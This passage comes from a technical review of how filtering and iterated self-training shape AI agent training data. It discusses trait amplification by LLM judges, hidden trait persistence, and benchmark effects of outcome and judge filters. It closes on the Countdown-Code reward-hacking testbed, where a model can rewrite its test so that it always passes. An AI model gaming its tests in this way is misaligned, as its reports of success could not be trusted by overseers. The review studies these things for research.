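| Half of each training set comes unfiltered from the original pool | 12% | 12% | 12% |
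| A tenth comes unfiltered from the original pool | 18% | 27% | 51% |
| Student shows the trait 90% as often as its data | 13% | 17% | 40% |
| Student shows the trait 80% as often as its data | 7% | 6% | 0% |
| Judge's r rises by 0.05 each round | 29% | 78% | 100% |

Fresh data helps a lot if there is plenty of it, but if only a tenth of the data is fresh, it mostly slows the process. Imperfect imitation can fully cancel the judge's preference. While a trait is rare, each round multiplies its share by roughly r, the strength of the judge's preference, times the fraction that survives imitation. If r is 1.2 and 80% survives, the trait's share shrinks by about 4% each round.

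A developer can separate the effect of filtering from that of training by recording the trait's share in the pool, in the kept set and in the next student's own attempts. The change in odds between the pool and the kept set gives r, and any further change comes from training. The same arithmetic applies to good traits, so a judge that slightly favours agents that check their work will spread that habit.

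### Loops that converge on the curator's taste

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a more general version of this result. Their example is an image generator that offers several pictures, from which a user picks one to enlarge. The curator sees K samples and picks x with probability proportional to e^R(x), where R is a fixed reward. The next model trains on the picks. As K grows, its output approaches

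pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^R(x) / E[e^R]

which is the one-round formula with e^R(x) in place of the acceptance rate. A reward difference of 0.18 between two kinds of output gives r = 1.2. Choosing from small groups weakens the effect. With K = 2, the same reward difference takes a 10% trait to about 21% after ten rounds instead of 41%.

In each round, the average of e^R, where R is the reward, rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^R, so the guaranteed gain is largest when outputs differ most in reward. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. The proof requires a bounded reward that never changes, a model that can fit any distribution exactly, and training on curated output alone. It also requires a starting model that already produces some of the highest-reward outputs.

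Ferbach and colleagues also show that, for large K, t rounds of this loop are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the starting model. A developer who only filters and fine-tunes is therefore optimising the judge's reward, with a penalty that gets weaker every round.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, tested the theory. Each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed a plane, the generator ended up producing only planes. A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward didn't specify a class, but the class proportions still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An LLM judge's unstated preferences could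 build up in the same way.

When real images made up two thirds of each training set, the class proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The theoretical guarantee that the loop stays near its starting point holds only if curated output makes up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of samples in each choice. That limit is one half for two samples and one eighth for eight. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 loop when the curation was malicious.

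Two later works relax other assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets the curator's preferences change along with the model, which changes where the loop can settle and adds a risk of preference drift. This is closer to the case where each student becomes the next judge. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) keeps preferences fixed but adds a second curator. An owner selects the model's training data, and the public then selects which outputs to keep and share. If their favourite outputs partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If there is no overlap, the owner determines which outputs survive, and the public can only choose among those.

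The owner has this power because the next model learns directly from the owner's selection, while the public's choices only enter the data pool. If two filters run in sequence on the same trajectories before training, and their verdicts are independent within each kind, their ratios multiply and the order doesn't matter. A rule with r = 1/1.2 would cancel a judge with r = 1.2. If both have r = 1.2, the combined ratio is 1.44, and the 10% trait reaches about 41% in five rounds instead of ten.

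### Chains of learners without a filter

A loop can also drift without any selection. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied a chain in which each learner hears sentences from the previous one, infers a language and produces sentences for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible language, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

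They proved that the chance of finding a given language far down the chain converges to its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke, because the prior influences every generation and the original data enters only once. In the curated loop, by contrast, the outcome always depends on what the starting model produced.

The result requires all learners to share the same prior and know how their predecessor produces sentences. Each learner must choose a language at random according to its updated probabilities. The chain must also be able to move between languages, or it can get stuck in the first one.

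The way learners choose a language strongly affects how common each language becomes. Suppose two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and learners start with a 60% preference for the first language. If learners choose at random as described, 60% of them end up with the first language. If each learner picks the more probable language instead, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives about 95%, and the figure is the same for any starting preference between 50% and 95%. A slight preference can therefore become an overwhelming one without any filter. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis, so language models may be closer to this second case.

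In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to language models and argue that repeated self-training amplifies the biases in a model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to identify a model's priors, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to check for drift, but it doesn't predict where a particular lineage will end up. When developers train every student from the same base model, that model is the closest thing to a shared prior, and students may return to its habits even if the filter treats every kind of trajectory alike.

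### Young's case for filtering again

Some researchers see repeated filtering as an opportunity. Young, in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, starts from evidence that removing harmful documents from pretraining data makes models safer with little loss of ability, and proposes doing it repeatedly. The proposal needs a corpus D, a written constitution that defines acceptable content, and a threshold for the harm score:

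1. Train a model on the current corpus, starting with D.
2. Have that model score every document in the corpus against the constitution.
3. Keep only the documents that score below the threshold.
4. Repeat with the smaller corpus.

Young expects the first model to catch slurs and explicit instructions for violence. The second model, trained on cleaner text, might recognise subtler cases. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, but Young found no systematic study of the practice.

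The process converges because each round only removes documents, so it must stop after at most |D| rounds, where |D| is the number of documents in the initial corpus. Young calls the final corpus self-consistent, meaning that a model trained on it would keep every document in it. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful content, then (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful content is left after n rounds. With p = 0.5, about 3% remains after five rounds.

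This kind of filtering could also make oversight easier. Reading documents is much easier than interpreting a network's weights, so an auditor could sample the final corpus and estimate how much bad material remains. The scores from successive models would also show where their interpretation of the same constitution had changed. A gentler version would reweight documents by how often they win comparisons instead of deleting them, which brings the proposal back to the one-round formula.

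The convergence proof is correct for a fixed corpus if training and scoring are deterministic, but it establishes very little. The corpus converges only because nobody adds documents back, so a filter that deleted documents at random would produce convergence too. An empty corpus also counts as self-consistent, because it has no document for the model to reject. The proof would apply to a developer who repeatedly filters one fixed pool of trajectories, but not to a lineage in which each student generates new ones.

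A corpus can be flawed even if a model trained on it approves every trajectory. Suppose every trajectory left in the pool ends without the agent checking its work. A model trained on them might treat this as normal and approve them all, and later models trained on the same data would still not learn to check their work.

The decay formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that each new model catches the same fraction of the harmful documents that all its predecessors missed. This assumption is quite demanding, though Young calls it weak. After the first round, the only harmful documents left are those the first model missed. If later models miss the same documents, the fraction of the original harmful documents that remains stays at 1 − p, however often the developer repeats the process.

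Good documents can also disappear round by round. The judge in the earlier calibration example removed 77% of bad trajectories and 21% of good ones. If it made independent errors in each of five rounds, less than 0.1% of the bad trajectories and only 31% of the good ones would remain. Young gives a bound on lost capability, based on how many documents are both harmful and useful. The bound is supposed to hold for any smaller corpus, but it leaves out useful, harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake. An empty corpus is a counterexample, because it contains nothing useful, yet the bound can still imply that most of the useful material survives.

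Young acknowledges several of these limits. The paper has no experiments because Young lacks the infrastructure to pretrain models and asks others to run them. Young also concedes that the process guarantees self-consistency, not agreement with human values, and that a vague constitution gives a flawed result. Returns may diminish as the remaining cases get harder. Documents that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and repeated filtering could concentrate such combinations.

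Young also concedes that a model might need to see harmful content to recognise it, but argues that a model trained on clean text would notice such content as unusual. That may be true of slurs, but a model that rejects whatever is unusual would also reject good trajectories that take an uncommon route. Trying a second round is still reasonable if people label a sample of what each round removes and keeps, since the theory gives little reason to trust the process without those labels.

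### Traits that fade down a lineage

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides the best evidence against assuming that every bias compounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a cynical view of people, then trained each generation on text from the one before. A judge scored the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

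With supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, most traits faded or stayed level. Larger training sets preserved traits better but did not strengthen them, and one trait held steady for 20 rounds. Some traits did grow, but the growth was sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 initial examples but nearly vanished by the sixth round in a run with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. In a similar test of a case where sycophancy had grown, the growth recurred in five of ten reruns. In a second setup, which trained models on free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. Models usually became less coherent when a trait grew in these fine-tuning experiments, and some "lucky" models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

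None of these fine-tuning loops had a filter, so r in the derivation was 1 and the formula predicts no growth. The experiments are good evidence that imitation alone rarely strengthens a trait, and the trait often weakened. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a judge favours the trait in every round.

Roe and colleagues also ran loops with a consistent preference, using direct preference optimisation to train each model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, and coherence mostly stayed high. Growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights, and the one exception stopped growing after the second round. Restarting is therefore a sensible precaution, although a filter could still shift the data that passes between generations.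 The models came from only two families, and all the prompts were single questions, so long agent trajectories remain untested.

A trait can also persist after it becomes hard to see. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on number sequences from its predecessor, and a rule removed any sequence that contained words. Research on subliminal learning covers how numbers can transmit a preference. The starting models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, averaged over three lineages. The untrained base model never mentioned owls.

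When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activations still showed the shift. A developer who tested the models only without that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because most of the number sequences from those lineages passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical. The rule also couldn't detect the preference, so it couldn't directly select for it.

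### A judge outside the loop

A model that judges its own outputs introduces a preference for its own writing, which could grow as the model develops. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training language models on their own outputs improved fluency but strengthened this preference. An obvious precaution is to keep the judge fixed while the model is trained.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested such a judge over ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on the ones that were kept. One version of the loop kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a separate model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. The judge checked whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether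 its meaning survived summarising.

Their main measure was how closely similar meanings went with similar sentence structures. It started at 0.41.

| Filter | Structure score after 10 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.33 |
| Evaluator's top 70% | 0.48 |

The unfiltered score rose to 0.47 in the third generation and then fell. Random filtering made no significant difference, which is consistent with the one-round formula, so the effect of filtering came from the evaluator's selection. LLaMA-2-13B belongs to the same family as the generator, but a check with Flan-T5-XL, from another family, supported the result.

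This is encouraging evidence for outside verification, although the passages were ordinary text rather than agent trajectories. Guo and colleagues also didn't test a version in which the model scored its own passages, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using a separate judge.

The evaluator didn't prevent every kind of drift. Without a filter, the share of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 87% over ten generations, as forms like "wrung" gave way to "wringed". With the evaluator, it still rose to 71%, even though every generation restarted from the same base model. A passage containing "wringed" can still answer a reader's questions, stay consistent and summarise well, so the error gave the evaluator little basis for rejecting it.

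## How the choice of filter changes an agent's performance

A filter can change the habits in a training set without changing how well the student model performs its tasks, so developers also need to know how filtering affects benchmark scores. The published results seem to conflict. On command-line tasks, keeping only successful trajectories lowered scores in two projects. Filtering with LLM judges raised scores in two others, one on command-line tasks and one on websites. Much of the conflict arises because the filters started from very different pools of trajectories.

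### Keeping only successful runs

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-Terminal, a family of command-line agents. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the tasks and their tests, then attempted the tasks as the teacher. To test filters, Pi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the resulting pool of trajectories and evaluated each student on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hand-written command-line tasks with their own tests.

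| Trajectories kept | Number | Benchmark tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Finished attempts only | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 2.5% of the tasks, so the outcome filter removed about three quarters of the improvement from training. If the margins are standard errors, the loss from keeping only passing attempts is 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss from keeping only finished attempts is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

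Pi and colleagues give two explanations: the filters removed more than half the data, and failed attempts show the student what errors look like and how to recover from them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no student was trained on a random set of 83,448 trajectories. Each student also went through its data twice, so the one trained on passing attempts received about 1,300 weight updates and the one trained on everything received about 4,100.

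Another result from the same project suggests that the amount of data isn't the only factor. The model composed some of the pool's tasks from a list of terminal skills (139,841 trajectories) and based the others on existing problems (124,366). A student trained only on the skill-based trajectories, unfiltered, also scored 12.4%, while one trained only on the problem-based trajectories scored 6.2%. Discarding the problem-based trajectories, nearly half the pool, therefore didn't lower the score. If attempts at the problem-based tasks passed more often, the outcome filter would have increased their share of the training data, which could account for much of the drop in score.

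A milder filter had little effect. Pi and colleagues also had 226,313 trajectories in which the teacher worked on existing mathematics and coding problems in a terminal. These had no tests, so the only way to filter by outcome was to drop unfinished attempts, which removed 13% of the trajectories. The score was 9.7% without the filter and 8.1% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

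In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, but gave it a written guideline for each task and removed the guidelines before training the students. About 2,300 of the 5,723 attempts passed their tests. The comparison includes a reduced set of the same size as the passing set, but not limited to passing attempts.

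| Training data | Number | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Reduced set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Passing attempts only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All attempts, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

Keeping only passing attempts lowered each student model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 5.6 points. Having less data accounted for 3.3 of those points, and the other 2.3 came from which trajectories remained. The 2.3-point drop amounts to two tasks out of 89 and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence on its own. Both students showed the same drop, which slightly strengthens the evidence.

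The method in the last row, which penalized the student for imitating anything in the failed attempts, did the most damage. Cheng and colleagues point out that a failed attempt contains many correct steps, which the penalty suppresses along with the mistakes. Masking only the harmful steps, as Slinko and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Cheng and colleagues think the failed attempts were valuable because they cover harder tasks and show more error correction. Their pool has one attempt per task, so dropping a failed attempt also drops the task. A developer who samples several attempts per task could keep a passing run for many hard tasks, and would lose less by filtering. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering hurt the students by removing the failed attempts themselves or only by removing the hard tasks.

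### Adding a judge after the tests

*Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain from a judge on command-line tasks. The teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, made 14,040 attempts at synthetic tasks, and 5,004 passed every test. The same model then reviewed the passing trajectories and kept 3,221, or 64%. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B on all the passing trajectories and another on only those the judge kept. Averaged over three runs each on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first solved 28.5% of tasks and the second solved 31.8%.

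The smaller set did better, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. In the same project, students generally improved as the number of judged trajectories grew, so a random cut from 5,004 to 3,221 is unlikely to have helped. But the gain of 3.3 points is only about three tasks, and its standard error is about 4 points if every attempt is treated as independent.

The judge mostly removed trajectories in which the task itself was faulty. Some tasks had code comments that revealed the solution, or expected-output files so complete that the agent could take a shortcut. The judge also removed very short trajectories, keeping none with fewer than five turns, but a one-line rule could have done the same. Without an experiment that adds only the length rule, it's hard to know how much of the 3.3-point difference required a judge.

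Pan and colleagues judged whole trajectories instead of the tasks alone because a model given isolated files often misjudges them. A trajectory shows whether the agent actually used the leaked hint.

The same model generated and judged every trajectory in the pool. Self-preference therefore couldn't favour one teacher over another, though it could favour the runs most typical of the model's style. Terminal-Bench uses programs instead of an LLM judge to score the student, so preference leakage can't have inflated the result.

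### A judge in place of tests

Developers often have no tests for synthetic tasks on websites, so an LLM judge has to decide whether the agent succeeded. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to invent 3,000 tasks on the six sites of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted web applications. For each task, the model wrote a hint about what success would look like. It then attempted the tasks without seeing the hints and judged the attempts with access to them.

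The judge accepted 2,322 of 2,999 trajectories (77%). Qwen3.5-9B solved 31.0% of 381 WebArena test tasks before training, 37.0% after training on all the trajectories, and 41.5% after training on only the accepted ones. The 4.5-point difference between the two trained models is about 17 tasks, and its standard error is about 3.5 points if their results are independent.

Lù and Reddy write that the unfiltered set had 40% more data, but 2,999 attempts is only 29% more than 2,322. The 40% could be right if it refers to training steps, because failed web attempts tend to be longer. For that, the 677 rejected attempts would have to average about 9.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for the accepted ones.

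They also trained students on smaller samples of the accepted trajectories.

| Accepted trajectories | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 285 | 32.0% |
| 715 | 37.0% |
| 1,430 | 40.2% |
| 2,322 | 41.5% |

Training on 715 accepted trajectories worked as well as training on all 2,999 unfiltered ones, even though the larger set contained every accepted trajectory, three times as many as the smaller set. The rejected attempts seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of the additional accepted ones.

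Another test varied the quality of the judge and kept the number of trajectories at 600. The student scored 37.8% when the judge had hints and 35.4% when it didn't. Removing the hints changed 632 of 2,968 verdicts. Of these, 144 changed from success to failure, so the other 488 must have changed from failure to success. (The text describes the 144 as false positives that the hints caught, which fits the 488 better.) The judge without hints therefore accepted most of the attempts it had previously rejected. This is decent evidence that a judge needs to know what the right answer looks like, although 2.4 points is only nine tasks. Training on the first 600-trajectory set also gave a slightly higher score than training on the set of 715, which gives some idea of the noise.

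As in *Meta-Task*, the teacher and the judge were the same model, and programs scored the final benchmark. Lù and Reddy haven't checked the judge against human labels, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

### Filtering on outcome and behaviour together

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an outcome filter and a behaviour filter, first separately and then together. Their agents train other models. Each agent gets a small base model, a GPU and five hours to improve the model's score on a target benchmark. The outcome filter keeps a trajectory only if the final model improved. The behaviour filter uses a rubric to remove bad patterns, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at any failures, or leaving a setting wrong so that the trained model never stops writing. Gao and colleagues don't report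 whether a person, a program or a language model applied the rubric.

The student model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its evaluation, PostTrainBench-Lite, combines three base models with four target benchmarks, for 12 settings. A score of 0 means no improvement on the base model, and 100 means matching the developer's instruction-tuned version of it. The student scored 5.8 before training.

| Filter | Overall | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | BFCL (tool calls) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | Settings improved |
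|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.7 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 7 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.1 | 4.1 | 32.6 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 53.3 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 9 of 12 |

Combining the two filters worked much better than using either alone. This makes sense if they catch different faults, because an agent can work carefully and still fail, or find an improvement by luck with a method that usually doesn't work. But BFCL alone accounts for more than half of the gap between using both filters and using only the behaviour filter, and the number of improved settings barely changed. Gao and colleagues give no error bars and don't report the sizes of the single-filter sets. It is believable that combining the filters helps, but the size of the gain could be quite different in a second run.

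Their outcome filter removed most attempts at difficult mathematics tasks, because those attempts rarely produced a better model. This left little training data relevant to AIME 2025. Cheng and colleagues suspected that their own filter had the same side effect.

Gao and colleagues also gave the teacher extra instructions about common faults to improve the pool of trajectories before filtering. In two samples of 100 trajectories, the share that passed the filters rose from 42% to 56% with the instructions, and the number of attempts that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3. Instructions can replace such attempts with better ones, while a filter can only remove them. Gao and colleagues left the instructions out of the agent's prompt at evaluation, much as Cheng and colleagues removed their guidelines before training.

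### When one model does everything

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model, GLM-4.6, is teacher, judge and student. The tasks are chains of up to five related code changes from real software projects. GLM-4.6 attempts each change, then compares its patch with the developers' patch and scores how closely they match. It can revise its work up to three times in response to the feedback, and the pipeline discards trajectories that score below 0.8.

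Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 239 of these trajectories raised its average score over six tests from 0.441 to 0.475, although the model did slightly worse on one, a simulated airline service desk. No stronger model was involved, so the improvement can't come from imitating one. *daVinci-Agency* treats the filter as crucial to the result.

This does not show that self-judging is safe in general. The judge was given the developers' patch, which leaves much less room for its own biases than an open rubric does. It may still reject a correct patch that solves the problem in an unusual way. GLM-4.6's feedback also helped change the trajectories it later accepted, so the method does more than filter.

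The choice of tasks also mattered a great deal. A version of the dataset built from isolated code changes had 2,786 examples, more than ten times as many, but lowered the average score to 0.315.

### Letting the student's predictions choose

The choice of which trajectories to keep can also depend on the student model. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for office work, coding and similar jobs in which a simulated user can change the files or the request midway. Their validity filter, which combined programs with an LLM judge, kept 24,732 of 77,729 trajectories, accepting runs with errors as long as the agent recovered. They then used the student's predictions to select 70% of these, or about 17,300.

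Zou and colleagues tried filtering trajectories by two measures. The first is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over the tokens that the agent wrote. It is high when the student model assigns those tokens low probability. They kept the middle 70% of trajectories, dropping those with the lowest and highest NLL.

The second measure, the rank–surprisal ratio (RSR), divides the average rank of the tokens by the NLL. A token has rank 1 if the student gave it the highest probability. Zou and colleagues kept the trajectories with the lowest ratios. This favours text whose tokens the student ranks near the top but gives only moderate probabilities. If the student ranks every token in a trajectory first with a probability of 30%, the ratio is about 0.8. If that probability is 95%, the ratio is about 19. If the student ranks every token 200th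 with a probability of 0.1%, the ratio is about 29, before the formula's cap on ranks.

Both methods select separately within ten length groups, which prevents them from simply favouring short or long trajectories.

| Student | Selection | ClawEval | PawBench | ClawMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | None | 72.38 | 27.88 | 32.67 |
| 9B | NLL | 72.95 | 29.39 | 40.10 |
| 9B | RSR | 71.74 | 28.48 | 39.91 |
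| 27B | None | 80.65 | 39.09 | 65.57 |
| 27B | NLL | 80.78 | 43.03 | 68.06 |
| 27B | RSR | 79.71 | 43.94 | 67.30 |
| 35B | None | 76.67 | 39.39 | 53.94 |
| 35B | NLL | 76.82 | 40.91 | 56.78 |
| 35B | RSR | 76.76 | 43.03 | 57.39 |

NLL selection improved all nine scores, though the gains on ClawEval are tiny. RSR improved seven and lowered the ClawEval scores of the 9B and 27B students. The results have no error bars and no comparison with training on a random 70% of the valid trajectories, and each method's nine scores come from only three students. Still, discarding 30% at random probably would not have helped this consistently.

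These results complicate the advice to keep a model's preferences out of its training data, because the student did better when trained on trajectories selected using its own predictions. Predictability may measure how much a particular student can learn from a trajectory rather than how good the trajectory is. The student learns little from text it already predicts, and perhaps can't use text that is far from anything it would write. Zou and colleagues found that the better measure varied with the student, and they recommend adjusting the filter to each student.

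The results give less support to letting a model keep whatever trajectories it prefers, because the NLL filter drops the most predictable 15% as well as the least predictable 15%. Unlike a judge that prefers its own style, it doesn't steadily reward the student's existing habits. It could still discard good trajectories, since those from a teacher whose style is improbable to the student will tend to fall in the least predictable 15%. The experiment also covered only one round, so it doesn't show what happens when the student becomes the next teacher.

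### Why the results disagree

The table below lists each comparison between a filtered set and a less filtered one. For Pi and colleagues, the standard error combines the margins they reported. For the next three projects, it is calculated as if every benchmark attempt were independent. This probably overstates the noise from the benchmark, since both student models attempt the same tasks, but it leaves out variation between training runs.

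| Experiment | Starting set | Filtered set | Change in score | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues, 8B | 264,207 attempts | 104,603 finished | −5.7 | 3.2 |
| Pi and colleagues, 8B | 264,207 attempts | 83,448 passing | −7.3 | 3.1 |
| Pi and colleagues, 8B | 226,313 attempts at ready-made problems | 196,940 finished | −1.6 | 2.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B | 2,300, not limited to successes | 2,300 passing | −2.3 | 4.7 |
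| Cheng and colleagues, 14B | 2,300, not limited to successes | 2,300 passing | −2.3 | 5.6 |
| Pan and colleagues, 32B | 5,004 passing | 3,221 passing and judged | +3.3 | 4.0 |
| Lù and Reddy, 9B | 2,999 attempts | 2,322 judged successful | +4.5 | 3.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, 35B | Outcome filter only | Both filters | +27.2 | Not available |
| Gao and colleagues, 35B | Behaviour filter only | Both filters | +22.6 | Not available |
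| Zou and colleagues, three students | 24,732 valid | About 17,300 selected by NLL | +0.1 to +7.4 | Not available |

Of the changes that have a standard error, only the loss from Pi and colleagues' outcome filter is more than twice that error. The others are individually suggestive at best.

**How much the filter discards.** The two filters with the largest measured losses removed 60% and 68% of their pools, while the judges and the NLL filter removed between 23% and 36%. The filters started from different pools, so these percentages don't show that mild filters help and strict ones hurt. Pan and colleagues' judge worked on trajectories that had already passed their tests, and the final set contains only 23% of the original 14,040 attempts. They didn't report a student trained on all 14,040, which might have done better or worse than either of theirs. Pi and colleagues measured the effect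 of requiring success, while Pan and colleagues measured the effect of a judge once success was already required, so their results don't contradict each other.

Failed attempts may help a weak student more than a strong one, which would explain why adding them to the training data helped Qwen3-8B but hurt Lù and Reddy's student. Qwen3-8B solved 2.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks before training, and a student that weak can learn a lot from a failed attempt, including how to format commands and read error messages. Similarly, Slinko and colleagues found that failed runs alone produced most of the improvement in coding agents. Lù and Reddy's student already solved 31.0% of its benchmark before training, so it had less to learn from failed attempts, which may mostly have taught it to fail. Nobody has tested this explanation by training a weak and a strong student on the same pool of attempts.

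The effect of a filter depends partly on how accurately it identifies success. A language model wrote Pi and colleagues' tests, with no reference solution to check them against, and a faulty test can reject correct work. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of the tasks, and the tests pass half of the correct attempts and 5% of the wrong ones. The filter would then keep 32% of the pool, almost exactly the share that Pi and colleagues' filter kept, and would discard half of the good trajectories. Perfect tests and a teacher that solves 32% of the tasks would give the same figure, so we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone which case is closer to the truth. Two other filters were based on better information about success. Pan and colleagues' pipeline accepts a task only if it has a working solution that passes the tests, and Lù and Reddy's judge had hints based on what was actually on the site.

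A strong teacher fails less often, so an outcome filter removes fewer trajectories. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Pi and colleagues' teacher scores 38.2% and Pan and colleagues' scores 52.5%. The choice of teacher can also matter more than the filter. Lù and Reddy trained an 8-billion-parameter student on accepted trajectories from one of three Gemini models, and it solved 36.2%, 27.0% or 24.9% of the WebArena tasks, depending on the teacher. That 11-point range is larger than the 4.5 points that the judge added. Even with the same teacher, how a developer generates the trajectories can matter more than how many there are. Cheng and colleagues' 8B student scored 15.7% with 5,700 trajectories, while Pi and colleagues' final 8B model scored 13.0% with about 490,000.

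It is safest for a developer to test an outcome filter against an unfiltered set before relying on it, especially if the student is weak and most attempts fail. The test should also record how much data remains after filtering and which tasks it covers. The amount of data mattered in Han's study, and the tasks covered mattered in Song and colleagues' study.

### The comparison that is still missing

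None of these experiments compares rules with related and unrelated judges on the same pool, using training sets of equal size. In both judge-only comparisons, the judge was also the teacher. The results show that such a judge can help, but not whether an outside judge would have helped more or a few well-chosen rules would have helped as much.

A suitable experiment would need two teachers of similar strength from different developers, A and B. Each makes several attempts at the same tasks, which have reliable tests. The experimenter then builds training sets from each teacher's passing attempts in four ways:

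- a random selection;
- the highest scores on a fixed set of rules, such as retries and steps relative to other attempts at the task;
- the highest scores from model A as judge;
- the highest scores from model B as judge, with the same rubric.

Every set should contain the same number of trajectories from each task, so that no filter gains an advantage from a better mix of tasks. The sets should also be close in total length, because a longer trajectory gives the student more to imitate. A fifth set, drawn at random from all attempts including failures, would show the effect of the tests.

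The student should come from a third developer. Otherwise, a judge might do well mainly because it favors text that resembles the student's own output, as in the Cowork-Gym experiment, rather than because of its relation to the teacher.

Using both pools separates the effect of a judge's relation to the model that generated the trajectories from the judge's general quality. Suppose students trained on A's trajectories solve 42% of the benchmark when A judges and 40% when B judges, while students trained on B's trajectories solve 38% when A judges and 39% when B judges. Judge A has a 2-point advantage on its own pool and a 1-point disadvantage on B's, so the relation adds 3 points in total across the two pools. If B were only a worse judge, A would have the same advantage on both pools, and subtracting one from the other would leave zero.

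Programs, never the judges, should score the students. Habits such as explanation length and how often the agent checks its work are also worth measuring, because students trained on different judges' selections might have equal benchmark scores but quite different habits.

The main obstacle to comparing filters is the amount of training and testing required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference when scores are near 40%, an experimenter needs roughly 4,200 benchmark attempts per filter, assuming the attempts are independent. That is 47 full runs per filter on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, and eight or nine on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Results also vary with the random seed, so each training set needs several training runs. With four filters, two pools and three seeds, the experimenter would have to train 24 student models, or 30 with the unfiltered sets.

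## Filtering out unwanted behaviour, and what survives

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a student model cheats or how it would act under pressure. Developers can look for trajectories that show unwanted behaviour and drop them before training. This works very well in some experiments and hardly at all in others, depending largely on whether the behaviour comes from a few bad examples or from a source that filtering can't remove.

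### Under 200 hacks in 15,599 passing solutions

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which cheating can be counted exactly. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It receives and returns two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. It can solve the puzzle honestly, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends only on whether the returned test passes. The true reward comes from a short program that checks the expression against the original puzzle. A hack is a run that earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

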